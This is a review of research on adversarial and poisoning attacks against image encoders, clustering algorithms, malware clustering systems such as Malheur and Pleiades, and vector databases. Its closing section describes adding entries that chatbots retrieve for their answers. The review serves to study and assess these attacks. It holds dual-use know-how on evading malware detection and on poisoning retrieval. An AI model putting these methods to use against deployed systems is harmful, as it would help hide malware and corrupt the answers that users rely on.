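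The impersonation test is the most direct evidence of harm. Petrov and Kwiatkowska altered pictures of cats so that their encoder features resembled those of dogs, and vice versa, then checked whether this fooled a classifier trained on the encoder's features. The attacker could not see the classifier. With 50 steps, about three-quarters of the attempts on MoCo v2 succeeded, as did 81% to 91% of those on the other self-supervised encoders.

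Adversarial training helped a lot against three-step attacks but very little against 50-step ones. Petrov and Kwiatkowska note that the longer attacks on the retrained encoders left distortions that a person could notice. That would help an operator who looks at the images, but not one who clusters millions of them automatically.

### Attackers who know only the feature extractor

Many companies build classifiers by downloading a public encoder and training a final layer on their own data. In *Headless Horseman*, Abdelkader, Curry and colleagues (2020) studied what an attacker could do with the encoder alone. Their attacks predate those on DINOv2 and were less effective, but the paper compares attackers with different knowledge.

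Two of their attackers had the labelled CIFAR-10 training data and a surrogate network. One ran PGD on the whole surrogate. The other ignored its final layer, averaged the features of each class, and pushed each image away from the average of its own class and towards those of the other classes. Both then tested their altered images on a separately trained network. With changes of up to 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel, the first attacker reduced that network's accuracy to 11.0% and the second to 10.6%. With changes half as large, accuracy was 35.2% and 37.6% respectively. Using the final layer made little difference, but both attackers still used labels.

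A third, "label-blind" attacker didn't know the target's data, its classes, or even how many classes there were. This attacker had a public network trained on ImageNet, including its original final layer. They ran an image through the network, picked an ImageNet class that ranked near the top but not first, and pushed the image towards that class. The image didn't need to show either the top-ranked class or the chosen one, because the attacker only needed a direction in which the features would change easily.

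The target was a network trained on ImageNet, with a new final layer for CIFAR-10. The attack lowered its accuracy from 77.9% to 33.8%. Random noise of the same size lowered it to 55.6%, about half as large a drop. The better-informed attackers lowered accuracy to 10.6%, but their target was a different kind of network, so the difference between the two results doesn't measure how much the labels help. Abdelkader and colleagues are also inconsistent about which network was the target, so it is unclear whether the attacker had exactly the same feature extractor.

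It matters whether the attacker has the same extractor as the target. When Pulfer and colleagues trained only a new final layer on DINOv2, their label-free attack on the public encoder left accuracy at 0.2%. When they retrained the whole network, the same attack left it at 92.4%. An attack that used a classifier on the original encoder did about as well against the retrained DINOv2, leaving accuracy at 92.0%, but it beat the label-free attack by about 9 or 10 percentage points against retrained versions of two other encoders.

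Not knowing how the operator prepares images can weaken an attack even more. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) repeated the retrieval attack on DINOv2 with smaller changes, and the score fell from 84.5 to 0.5. Blurring every image before it reached the encoder raised the score under attack to 81.6. A stronger attack, which averages gradients over randomly transformed copies of the image, reduced that to 75.0. Neither attack accounted for the blur, but an attacker who knew about it could include it when computing the gradient.

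The strongest current attacks on closed models that answer questions about images use the same label-free approach. The attacker moves an image's features towards those of another image in several public encoders, and relies on the attack transferring to the closed model. *Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that such an attack succeeded 61.6% of the time after 300 steps from a random start, and 63.4% of the time after only 50 steps when a trained network supplied the starting point.

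### When true labels make the attack weaker

Giving the attacker the true labels can even make a model look safer than it is. Kurakin and colleagues found this when they trained an ImageNet classifier on images altered with FGSM and tested it on other images altered the same way. The classifier was more accurate on the attacked images (86.2% to 88.7%, depending on the size of the changes) than on unaltered ones (76.6%).

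Kurakin and colleagues called the effect label leaking. Because the true label decides the direction of FGSM's single step, a network trained on many such images can learn to read the label from the pattern the step leaves. They count a label as leaked if the network classifies an image correctly when the attack used the true label, but incorrectly when it did not. In an older classifier for handwritten digits, they found 79 leaked labels in 10,000 images, too few to hide the damage from the attack.

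They reported that the effect vanished when the attack did not use true labels, and also when it took several steps, probably because the changes were then harder to predict. They advised researchers who test robustness with one-step attacks to use the model's most likely answer instead of the true label.

Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, disagreed about the cause. They saw the same effect without giving the attack any true labels, and argued that it follows naturally from training on one-step attacks. In their networks, slightly altering an image often produced a gradient that pointed somewhat against the original one. Moving further in the original direction then lowered the loss, so a single large step could overshoot and leave the network more accurate than before.

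If they are right, the attack needs more steps as well as a replacement for the true label. The number of steps made a large difference in Kurakin and colleagues' own experiments. They trained another classifier on one-step attacks towards the least likely class, which use no true labels. It scored 73.9% against large one-step changes, but only 1.5% when the attack took many small steps towards the same class.

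Label leaking probably did not inflate RUC's results, because Park and colleagues did not train RUC on attacked images. The risk is greater for clustering defences that are trained on such images and then tested with a one-step attack based on the true labels.

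## What can an attacker do who can only query the system?

The attacks in the previous section need the model's weights. Someone who uploads photos to a clustering service sees only its output, which is either cluster probabilities or final assignments. Chhabra and colleagues designed their 2022 attack on deep clustering for attackers who see the probabilities, and also tried it on a commercial service that returns only assignments. It did a lot of damage in both cases, but it probably relied on more than queries.

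### A network that generates the changes

The attack starts from the model's own answer for the unaltered image. If M is the list of cluster probabilities for image x, and C(x + δ) is the list after a change δ to the pixels, the attacker's problem is:

> maximise ‖M − C(x + δ)‖, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The formula uses no true labels, and both lengths in it are Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of squares. Suppose an image has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 of belonging to two clusters. Changing these to 0.6 and 0.4 scores 0.42 and leaves the image in its cluster, while changing them to 0.2 and 0.8 scores 0.99 and moves it to the other cluster.

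Chhabra and colleagues do not solve this separately for every image. They train a neural network, the generator, which takes an image and outputs a change to it. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell altered images from unaltered ones, while the generator learns to fool it. Such a pair is a generative adversarial network (GAN). In effect, the generator minimises

> L_GAN − α₁ · L_attack + α₂ · L_size

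L_GAN is low when the discriminator classifies altered images as originals. L_attack is the average distance between the cluster probabilities before and after the image is altered, and L_size is the average amount by which the changes exceed ε. The weights α₁ and α₂ set the trade-off. Since an untrained generator outputs random changes, the attack doesn't get stuck at the unaltered image, where the distance is zero.

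They altered every test image and measured accuracy (ACC) on six deep clustering models:

| Model | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | STL-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 79 → 10 | 43 → 7 | 85 → 12 |
| MiCE | 83 → 44 | 44 → 20 | 62 → 43 |
| NNM | 84 → 41 | 48 → 15 | 81 → 25 |
| SCAN | 82 → 48 | 51 → 14 | 79 → 22 |
| SPICE | 92 → 36 | 54 → 15 | 94 → 16 |
| RUC | 90 → 33 | 53 → 26 | 87 → 30 |

CIFAR-100 counts as 20 broad classes here, so its lowest possible ACC is 5%. For the other two data sets it is 10%.

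The models mostly failed by collapsing most images into one cluster. Under attack, CC put practically all the STL-10 images into a single cluster. SPICE put most of them in the cat cluster, so it still clustered 99% of the cats correctly but no more than 17% of any other class. An operator can notice without labels that nearly all the images are in one cluster.

A real attacker would rarely control every image, though. A frozen model processes each image separately, so altering some images doesn't change how it clusters the rest. If 5% of the STL-10 images came from the attacker, SPICE's overall accuracy would fall from 94% to about 90%. The attack is better suited to hiding particular images than to ruining the whole clustering.

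Chhabra and colleagues also tested whether a defender could filter out the altered images first. They ran SSD, a self-supervised anomaly detector, on 8,000 images from each data set after altering about half of them. On average it caught 11.7% of the altered images on CIFAR-10, 19.4% on CIFAR-100 and 11.7% on STL-10. Judging these figures also requires the share of unaltered images that SSD flags, because a detector that flagged 12% of all images at random would catch 12% of the altered ones.

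### Did the attacker only send queries?

Chhabra and colleagues call the attack black-box because the attacker doesn't know which model the target is and sees only its probabilities. The difficulty is in training the generator. Each update to the generator's weights depends on how those weights affect the pixels, multiplied by how the pixels affect the cluster probabilities. The attacker can compute the first factor because they own the generator, but the second is the target's gradient, which a black-box attacker doesn't have.

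An attacker can estimate a gradient from queries. The simplest way is to change one pixel value slightly, query again, and divide the change in the answer by the change in the pixel value. A colour image from STL-10 has 96 × 96 × 3 = 27,648 values, so estimating the full gradient this way would take that many extra queries. Methods such as NES and SPSA change all the values at once in random directions. They need far fewer queries, though usually at least two per estimate.

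Chhabra and colleagues mention no such step in describing the training, and their query counts make one unlikely. They count each batch of 256 images the generator sends to the model as one query. For CC, they report 5,148 queries on CIFAR-10, 5,382 on CIFAR-100 and 2,150 on STL-10. The 60,000 images in each CIFAR data set make 234 full batches, and the 13,000 labelled images in STL-10 make 50. At one query per batch, the reported counts equal exactly 22, 23 and 43 passes through the data.

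The generator most likely learned from gradients passed back through the victim model. The experiments used PyTorch, which computes these gradients automatically when both networks run in the same program. In that case, the attack is white-box while the generator trains and needs no access to the model afterwards. This might also help explain why the attack beat a version of SPSA that used the model's predicted labels, since SPSA relies only on queries.

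If the generator trained on all the images, its training data included the ones on which Chhabra and colleagues tested it, at least for CC.

Counting in batches also makes the number of queries look smaller than it is. The smallest count in the study, 2,150 batches, is about 550,000 images, and the largest, 11,360 batches for NNM on CIFAR-100, is 2.9 million. Training the generator against RUC on STL-10 took 3,380 batches, or about 865,000 images, which is 108 for each of the 8,000 test images. A trained generator needs no further queries, so the number of queries per altered image falls as the attacker alters more images. Someone who wants to hide one photo would still need all the training queries.

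The attacker also has the model's data set. The generator needs thousands of images to learn from, but the formula doesn't require them to be the target's own images, so similar ones might work.

### How large were the changes?

The damage to RUC is not directly comparable with the results of Park and colleagues' own test, because the two studies limit the size of the changes differently.

The appendix of Chhabra, Sekhari and Mohapatra (2022) lists the limits for most of the models. For SCAN on STL-10, the limits are a total length of 19.55 and a "clamping" value of 0.12, which is presumably the most any pixel value may change. Changing all 27,648 values by 0.12 would give a total length of 0.12 × √27,648, or 19.95. The two limits are therefore almost equivalent, and the second is easier to compare with FGSM and BIM, which also limit the change to each value.

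The size of a 0.12 change depends on the scale of the pixel values. If they run from 0 to 1, it is about 31/255, nearly four times the largest change that Abdelkader and colleagues allowed. Many image models first rescale the colours, which makes differences about four times larger. If the generator's changes were measured on that scale, 0.12 would be only about 8/255 of the original brightness range.

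The limits also differ from model to model, with clamping values from 0.03 to 0.3, so the accuracy table doesn't rank the models by robustness. On CIFAR-10, RUC's accuracy fell to 33% and SCAN's to 48%, although Chhabra and colleagues found that RUC generally required larger changes. The limits listed for SPICE on STL-10 contradict each other, because a clamping value of 0.2 allows a total length of at most 33 on images of that size, but the appendix gives 104. The paper therefore gives no reliable size for the changes that caused the steepest fall in the table, from 94% to 16%.

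The two tests also use different amounts of computation, so comparing them can't show how much labels help. Still, an attack with no true labels in its formula defeated a model that its designers had reported to be robust.

### Attacks built on a different model

An attacker who really lacks the weights can train the generator against a public model and hope that the altered images transfer. Chhabra and colleagues tested all pairs of their six models. The next table gives the NMI of RUC and SPICE on CIFAR-10:

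| Images built against | NMI of RUC | NMI of SPICE |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unaltered) | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| The target itself | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| SCAN | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| SPICE | – | 0.23 |
| RUC | 0.26 | – |
| NNM | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| MiCE | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| CC | 0.83 | 0.84 |

The table leaves out the two cross pairs. Images built against SPICE lowered RUC's NMI to 0.53, and images built against RUC lowered SPICE's to 0.51. Transfer thus ranged from almost nothing to about two-thirds of the direct damage. SCAN made the best surrogate for RUC, as expected, since the RUC model in this test was built on SCAN. On STL-10, SCAN's images lowered RUC's NMI from 0.78 to 0.26, almost as far as images built against RUC itself (0.25). An operator who adds a defence to a public model therefore can't rely on secrecy to protect the resulting model. CC's images may have transferred badly because their changes were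 the smallest, with a clamping value of 0.03 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.2 for SCAN.

Some of the other transfer results are doubtful. On STL-10, images built against SPICE appear to raise MiCE's NMI from 0.56 to 0.87, which is also SPICE's score on unaltered images. The labels in that part of the results are probably mixed up.

The test on Face++, a commercial service that groups photos by person, also relied on transfer. Face++ returns only a group number for each photo, with no probabilities. Chhabra and colleagues trained CC as a surrogate on all of Extended Yale Face B, which has 500 photos of each of 28 people, and then trained a generator against the surrogate. Because Face++ limits the rate of uploads, they sent it only ten photos per person, 280 in all. Over ten random selections of photos, the average NMI was about 0.97 for the originals and 0.62 for the altered versions.

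That drop is bigger than it may seem, because chance agreement is high with so few photos per person. Dividing 280 photos at random into 28 groups of ten would give an average NMI of about 0.37.

This attacker knew neither the algorithm behind Face++ nor its weights, and didn't need the names of the people in the photos. But they had the entire data set from which the 280 photos came, and they altered every photo in the album. Someone who slips a few photos into another person's album has neither advantage. The upload limit made a surrogate necessary, because training a generator directly on Face++ would have taken hundreds of thousands of photos.

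Omari, Kim and Montague (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification with k-means*, used a supervised network as the surrogate to attack k-means, an algorithm that assigns each item to the cluster with the nearest centre. They trained the network on handwritten digits (MNIST) and altered images with an iterated form of FGSM, using the true labels. This reduced the accuracy of k-means from about 92% to 43%. They also used the same network, without training it on clothes, to alter Fashion-MNIST images, which reduced accuracy from about 79% to 38%.

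The labels can hardly have mattered in the second case. Label 3 means a dress in Fashion-MNIST but the digit 3 to the network, so the attacker could learn nothing useful about clothes from it. The size of the changes probably mattered more. Omari and colleagues set ε to 1 in these tests, which would allow any change to pixels that run from 0 to 1.

### Trial and error against classical clustering

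Classical algorithms such as k-means have no neural network to pass gradients through, and a tiny change to an item usually leaves the clusters unchanged. Attackers therefore have to search by trial and error. They alter some items, rerun the algorithm on the whole collection, and keep the changes that work best.

In their suspicion-free attack, Chhabra and colleagues altered a single item to make other, unaltered items change cluster. They called these items spill-over samples. A small example shows how this can happen. K-means tries to minimise the total squared distance between items and the centres of their clusters. Take seven items on a line, at 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10 and 10, and move one of the 5s to 6:

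| Clusters | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|
| Both middle items on the left | 21.2 | 26.8 |
| Both middle items on the right | 27.0 | 22.75 |
| Only the altered item on the right | – | 24.67 |

Before the attack, the best solution groups both middle items with the three on the left. Afterwards, it groups both with the two on the right, including the 5, which the attacker did not change.

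The attack picks the item in one cluster that lies nearest to the centre of the other, then searches for the change to that item that shifts the most items, as measured by the distance between clusterings that Biggio and colleagues proposed. It keeps the altered item from becoming an outlier, because an operator might delete outliers. The attacker has the complete data but does not know the algorithm and has only an approximate version of its distance measure. The method handles two clusters at a time, and only if a straight line or its higher-dimensional equivalent can separate them.

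Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo (2020), in *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering*, dropped the requirement of linear separability and allowed the attacker to alter many items at once. Their search minimises

> similarity of the clusterings before and after + λ × (number of altered values) × (largest alteration)

The second term favours attacks that are hard to notice. The search is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate attacks. In each round it picks a candidate at random, with better ones more likely to be picked. It then mixes this candidate with the latest one and adds random changes to produce a new candidate. To speed up the search, all changes point from the centre of the attacked cluster towards the centre of the other. The search used 110 queries, far fewer than the GAN attack, but each query requires clustering the entire collection.

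Cinà and colleagues compared the two methods on pairs of handwritten digits, altering one image in a few hundred and allowing the same largest change per pixel:

| Digits | Images that changed cluster, Chhabra and colleagues | Images that changed cluster, Cinà and colleagues | Altered pixels, Chhabra and colleagues | Altered pixels, Cinà and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 and 2 | 2 | 12 | 413 | 30 |
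| MNIST, 4 and 1 | 11 | 12 | 152 | 75 |
| UCI Digits, 9 and 8 | 21 | 21 | 54 | 7 |
| UCI Digits, 4 and 1 | 24 | 24 | 14 | 7 |

In the last row, one altered image moved about 7% of the 363 images. Cinà and colleagues also noticed that the earlier attack made some pixels brighter than the image format allows. Clipping them to valid values reduced the count from 24 to 21 in the last row and from 11 to 9 for the MNIST digits 4 and 1.

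Neither method uses true labels, but both require the attacker to hold the full data set and to have the operator's algorithm cluster it repeatedly with small alterations. An outsider who contributes a few files to a malware collection can do neither. Cinà and colleagues relaxed the first requirement in one experiment by building the attack on one sample of 1,600 Fashion-MNIST images and applying it to another. The quality of the clustering still fell, but both samples came from the same two classes of the same data set, so the surrogate was about as good as an attacker could hope for.

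Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra (2019), in *Strong Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Unsupervised Machine Learning Models*, suggest how an attacker might start without labels. They assume that the operator trained the model on public data and offers it as an online service. The attacker submits the public data and records the cluster assigned to each item, which also reveals the number of clusters. The attacker then uses these answers in place of labels to choose which items to alter and to check whether an alteration worked.

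The experiment is weaker evidence. Chhabra and colleagues altered 25 digits to fool each of four clustering algorithms, and all 100 altered digits fooled all four. But they allowed changes of up to 40 to pixel values that range only from 0 to 16, so an attack could push a pixel far beyond white. They describe this transfer between algorithms as a worst case and expect less of it with smaller changes.

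### Changing people's recorded groups

Some clustering algorithms take each person's protected group, such as their age group, as an input and try to give every cluster a fair mix of groups. *Robust Fair Clustering* (Chhabra, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who can change some people's recorded groups, for example through a security flaw, and wants to make the clusters less fair to everyone else.

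They measured fairness mainly with Balance, which compares each group's share of a cluster with its share of the whole population and takes the worst case. The best possible value is 1, and 0 means that some cluster contains nobody from one of the groups. In their small example, the attacker controls 6 of the 20 items, and the other 14 are split evenly between two groups. After the attack, one cluster contains four of those 14, only one of which belongs to the first group. That group's share is 1/4 in the cluster and 1/2 overall, so Balance falls from 1 to 0.5.

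The attacker repeatedly queries the algorithm with different group memberships and keeps the set that lowers Balance the most. With control of 15% of the memberships, the results were:

| Algorithm and data | Balance before | After the attack | After random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFD, Office-31 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| KFC, Office-31 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| SFD, MNIST-USPS | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
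| KFC, MNIST-USPS | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.61 |

A third algorithm, FSC, started at or near zero on both data sets. The groups in these tests were image sources, such as two types of camera, rather than groups of people.

Random changes caused much of the loss of fairness in some cases and all of it in one. This may be partly because Chhabra and colleagues chose starting points with a fairly high Balance, which almost any change is likely to lower. Clustering accuracy changed much less than fairness and sometimes rose, so an operator who monitored only accuracy could miss the attack.

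The attacker needs no ground-truth labels and, in this threat model, only partial knowledge of the data. But calculating Balance for the people outside the attacker's control requires knowing which groups they belong to. The operator has that information because the algorithm needs it, but an outsider might not. An attacker without it could still make random changes, which would have worked just as well for SFD on MNIST-USPS.

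Chhabra and colleagues propose CFC as a defence. It combines clusterings of many random subsets of the data so that a few false memberships have less influence. Under the same attack, CFC's Balance stayed at 0.61 on Office-31 and fell from 0.44 to 0.37 on MNIST-USPS.

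## How much does knowing the data help an attacker who adds points to it?

The attackers who used trial and error against classical clustering had the whole collection and altered items already in it. An outsider who sends files to a honeypot can only add items and can't see the rest of the collection. Knowing the data should help most with adding items, because whether an added item does damage depends on where it lands relative to the others.

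### Bridging two clusters

Much of the evidence concerns single-linkage clustering, an algorithm that security researchers have often used to group malware. It starts with every item in its own cluster and repeatedly joins the two closest clusters until no two lie within a chosen cut-off distance. The distance between two clusters is the distance between their closest members.

Suppose a clustering algorithm links items that are within a cut-off distance of 3, and the data are six items on a line at 0, 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8. The algorithm finds two clusters because the gap between 2 and 6 is 4. An attacker who knows the data can merge them by adding an item at 4, which is 2 away from each cluster. This is called a bridging attack. An attacker who knows only that the items lie between 0 and 8 would have to guess. An item placed uniformly at random in that range merges the clusters if it lands between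 3 and 5, which has a probability of 1/4.

The odds get worse as the number of features grows. Suppose the six items lie along the middle of a square with sides of 8, or of a cube, or of its equivalent in more dimensions. The new item must still land within 3 of both clusters, but it can now miss in other directions as well:

| Number of features | Chance that a random item merges the clusters |
|---|---|
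| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 9.7% |
| 3 | 3.3% |
| 10 | 0.0002% |

An attacker who knows the data needs one item in every case, halfway between the clusters.

### Random items compared with bridges

Biggio and colleagues tried both strategies in their 2013 experiments. They gave the attacker perfect knowledge throughout, but their random attack uses only the range of each feature, so it can stand in for an attacker who doesn't know the data. The next table shows how many pieces each original cluster ended up in, on average:

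| Data | Features | Share of items added | Random | Best of several random items | Bridging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy data | 2 | 20% | 1.15 | 1.40 | 3.85 |
| Malware | 6 | 5% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.76 |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 1% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 33.9 |

(The paper's formula takes the most fragmented cluster instead of the average. But that would give a whole number in each of the five runs, and five whole numbers can't average 1.15.)

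None of these attacks uses ground-truth labels. A bridging attacker looks for the places where added points would change the clustering most, as measured by the distance between clusterings. In the malware and digit data, the random items formed their own clusters.

The attack was designed to merge clusters but mostly split them, because the algorithm could choose a new cut-off after each addition. Suppose the items are at 0, 2, 4, 8, 10 and 12, and the attacker adds one at 6. All the gaps are now 2, so any cut-off gives either one cluster or seven. Biggio and colleagues assumed that the algorithm picks whichever result is closer to the clustering before the attack. A single cluster would change the grouping of nine pairs of the original items and seven clusters would change six, so the algorithm picks seven, and each original cluster splits into three. A real operator couldn't follow this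 rule, because it requires knowing the clustering without the attack. The rule favours the defender, so the attack might do more damage in practice.

The figure of 33.9 for the digits mainly reflects a limit on the number of clusters. The algorithm could produce at most 100, and it reached that limit when the attacker had added only 0.2% of the items, or about two images to a collection of 990. Three original clusters split into 33.9 pieces each make about 100. Very few of the resulting clusters mixed different digits. The operator would see many small clusters, which is a nuisance but easy to notice.

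Random placement is also a weak baseline, because an attacker without the target's data could collect similar data and look for gaps in that. The differences in the table are therefore closer to the most that knowing the data could help an attacker than to how much it usually helps.

The "best of several" attacker adds items one at a time. For each addition, the attacker tries several random candidates, reruns the clustering on the real data with each, and keeps the one that works best. On the malware data, this merged some of the original clusters but didn't split any. Each final cluster contained members of 1.34 original clusters on average, compared with 1.12 for the bridging attack in the table. So an attacker who can test guesses on the real system may do some damage without working out where the items are.

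### The attack on Malheur

The next year, some of the same researchers attacked Malheur, an open-source program that malware analysts used to group malware by behaviour (Biggio, Rieck and colleagues, 2014, *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering*). Malheur's users run each sample in an isolated environment and record its system calls, which are its requests to the operating system. In the configuration tested, the researchers represented each sample as a list of about 80 yes-or-no features recording which kinds of event occurred.

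An attacker can't put a bridge just anywhere, because a program can't make half a system call and removing calls might break the malware. Biggio and colleagues therefore took one of the two samples on either side of a gap and added behaviours from the other until the new sample was as close to equidistant from both as possible. The new sample could still be too far from both to connect them.

Biggio and colleagues tested two collections. The first had 3,131 samples gathered up to 2009, and they attacked a random half of it. Random additions again had no effect, but the strongest bridging attack reduced 40 clusters to 5 when the attacker's samples made up 2% of the data, and to a single cluster at 5%. On the second collection, 657 samples from 2013, the attack stalled before it had merged all the clusters, because the remaining bridges were too far from them. Biggio and colleagues suggest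 that the newer data had too few features, but it had 78 compared with 85 in the older data, so this can hardly be the whole explanation.

The damage on the newer data was still large, and probably larger than the paper suggests. The distance between the clusterings before and after the attack reached 250, which the paper describes as 250 changed pairs. But the distance is the square root of a count that includes each changed pair twice. A value of 250 therefore means about 31,000 changed pairs, or 58% of all pairs among the 329 samples.

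The study also compared versions of the attack with and without labels. One version chose each bridge to lower the F-measure, a score of how well the clusters match the true malware families, which requires knowing the family of every sample. The other version used no labels and chose each bridge to change the clustering as much as possible. It performed about as well, so labels added little for an attacker who already had the data.

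Biggio and colleagues left testing an attacker with surrogate data to future work, so it is unknown how much knowing the real data helped their attacker. They also gave the attacker the cut-off distance, but suggest that someone without it could assume a low value and add more samples to be safe. For classical clustering, the closest test to one with surrogate data is by Cinà and colleagues, who swapped one sample of clothing images for another from the same source. *Sonic* limits the attacker to a small share of the data but lets them know how the algorithm works internally, which speeds up the attack.

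### Hiding an item needs only local knowledge

Not every attacker wants to disrupt the whole clustering. A malware author may just want a new program to end up in a particular existing cluster. The attacker can move the item towards the nearest member of that cluster, as far as the permitted change allows:

> a′ = a + α(d − a), with α = min(1, d_max / ‖d − a‖)

Here a is the attacker's item, d is the nearest member of the chosen cluster, and d_max is the largest permitted change. Suppose the attacker's item is at 13 on the first line above, where the nearest cluster has items at 6, 7 and 8, and the cut-off is 3. With d_max = 2, the item moves to 11, which is within 3 of the item at 8, so it joins the cluster. The attacker needed to know only the cut-off and the item at 8, and the items at 0, 1 and 2 made no difference.

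Biggio and colleagues tested this in 2013 by hiding 100 images of the digit 3 in a cluster of 330 images of the digit 6. With a limit of about 3 to 4 on the length of the change (each pixel ran from 0 to 1), all the 3s joined the 6s, and an altered 3 still looked like a 3. With a higher limit, the attack worked less well because some of the altered 3s had been connecting the rest to the 6s, and moving them closer to the 6s left a gap between them and the other 3s.

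The attacker in this test had perfect knowledge, but the formula uses very little of it. A malware author with one sample from a harmless-looking cluster could try the same attack. They would need to know more only to be sure that it worked or left the other clusters unchanged.

### Three levels of knowledge against a real detector

In *Practical Attacks Against Graph-based Clustering*, Chen, Monrose and colleagues (2017) directly compared attackers who had different amounts of data. They attacked Pleiades, a commercially deployed system for finding infected computers. Some malware generates long lists of domain names, most of which don't exist, and tries them until it reaches its controller. Pleiades collects the failed lookups and clusters the names that the same computers tried. A supervised classifier then checks whether the names in each cluster resemble those of a known malware family.

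In the first attack, every infected computer looks up a decoy name for each name that the malware generates. The real names and the decoys then have the same pattern of lookups, so they land in the same cluster, and the mixture no longer resembles the malware family. Chen and colleagues rebuilt Pleiades, ran it on twelve days of traffic from a large telecommunications company, and gave the attacker three levels of knowledge:

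- **Minimal:** the attacker sees only their own infected computers and public information, and invents decoys from common English words.
- **Moderate:** the attacker also has traffic from a US university as a surrogate, and takes decoys from it. Only 227 of its 210,000 nonexistent names also appeared in the company's traffic.
- **Perfect:** the attacker has the company's own traffic.

Before the attack, the classifier gave most clusters a 100% probability of belonging to the right family. An attacker with minimal knowledge reduced this probability to zero for 84% of the clusters, although it stayed as high as 80% for some. An attacker with more knowledge could reduce even the highest probability to 10%. Knowing the data made the attack more reliable, but an attacker without it could still hide most of the malware.

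This attack needs so little data for the same reason hiding does. The decoys have to sit next to the attacker's own items, which the attacker controls. But all three attackers knew the features, the algorithm and its settings, and could check their decoys against the classifier or a copy trained on public malware lists. So the comparison measures only the value of knowing the data.

In the second attack, the infected computers share fewer names, until Pleiades no longer groups them together. Every name given up makes the malware harder to control. An attacker with the data can find the smallest reduction that works, while one without it has to guess. About 75% of the possible attack settings worked, so even a random choice would usually succeed. After Chen and colleagues adjusted the clustering settings to resist the attacks, the success rate fell to 25%. The ability to check the result in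 advance then matters much more.

### Making clusters unfair

An attacker's goal can depend on the whole collection. *Fairness Degrading Adversarial Attacks Against Clustering Algorithms* (Chhabra, Singla and Mohapatra, 2021) studies an attacker who adds items to make clusters less fair to groups such as women or an ethnic minority. The target is k-median clustering, which picks k items as centres to minimise the total distance from each item to its nearest centre.

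The attacker first searches for the set of centres that would give the lowest Balance, the fairness score that is 0 when some cluster contains nobody from one of the groups. They then add copies of those centres until the algorithm chooses them. For example, suppose the algorithm must choose one centre from items at 0, 1 and 2. The best centre is the item at 1, with a total distance of 2, while the item at 2 has a total of 3. If the attacker adds two copies of the item at 2, the total for the item at 1 rises to 4 and the total for the item at 2 stays at 3, so the centre moves to 2.

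Chhabra and colleagues tested the attack on records of bank customers, credit card holders and adults from a census, with two to four clusters. Balance fell to 0 in every case where it was not already 0. With two clusters, the attack had to add points equal to 0.22% of the bank data (about 100 records), 0.67% of the credit card data and 6% of the census data. With four clusters, it had to add 4.2% for the bank data and 3% for the credit card data.

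This attacker knows the data, the algorithm, the fairness measure and everyone's group. Without the data, an attacker could pull a centre to some location by adding enough copies of a point there, but wouldn't know which location would harm fairness. Chhabra and colleagues didn't test a less informed attacker or random additions, so their results don't show how much each kind of knowledge contributed.

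### Adding entries to a store of embeddings

The same question arises for search systems that compare meanings instead of words. An encoder turns each document into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, and a vector database stores the embeddings. When someone enters a query, the system encodes it in the same way and returns the documents with the nearest embeddings. Many chatbots search this way to find material for their answers. An attacker who adds entries wants them to appear in the results for as many queries as possible, without knowing the queries in advance.

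Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* that the centre of the data is a good place for an attacker to add points. Suppose each item consists of 1,000 independent random numbers with a variance of 1. The squared distance between two items averages 2,000, but the squared distance from an item to the centre averages only 1,000. With so many numbers, distances vary little, so practically every item is closer to the centre than to any other item. With 10 numbers per item, the averages are 20 and 10, but distances vary much more. About one pair in nine has a squared distance below 10, so many items are closer to another item than to the centre.

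Li and colleagues call their method the Black-Hole attack. Putting the entries at the centre of the whole collection was only moderately effective because real documents cover many topics, so they divided the collection into more than 3,000 clusters and put entries at the centre of each. The next table gives the attacker's share of the top ten results for three collections of questions and documents, all encoded with Contriever, a public encoder. The added entries equalled 1% of the collection.

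| What the attacker has | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the stored embeddings | 77.0% | 54.9% | 52.9% |
| A tenth of the stored embeddings | 61.9% | 19.3% | 26.4% |
| No stored embeddings, but the same encoder and public questions | 93.4% | 39.0% | 81.5% |

The first two attackers work from the embeddings alone, so they don't need the encoder. When they had only a tenth of the data, their attacks lost between a fifth and two-thirds of their effect. The third attacker collected questions from public data sets, encoded them, and put entries at the centres of clusters of questions.

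The third attacker beat the first on two of the three collections, even though the first knew more. The first attacker aimed at the documents, and questions tend to lie in a somewhat different region from the documents that answer them. The third attacker used public questions, which showed where real questions would land. In principle, knowing more can't make the best possible attack worse, since an attacker can ignore what they know. The third attacker's advantage disappeared where questions and documents looked alike. Its attack had little effect on four of the 14 collections tested, including one from Quora, where the documents are themselves questions.

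In an experiment on 138 million documents, Li and colleagues ruled out overlap between the public questions and the test questions. The attacker's share was 81.5% with public questions and 64.0% with all the stored embeddings.

The attack using public questions was also harder to detect. One defence uses a small sample of the database's own entries as search queries and removes any entry that the searches return unusually often. On HotpotQA, it reduced the first attacker's share from 77.0% to 7.1%, but the third attacker's only from 93.4% to 91.9%. The sample consisted of documents, so the searches seldom returned entries aimed at questions.

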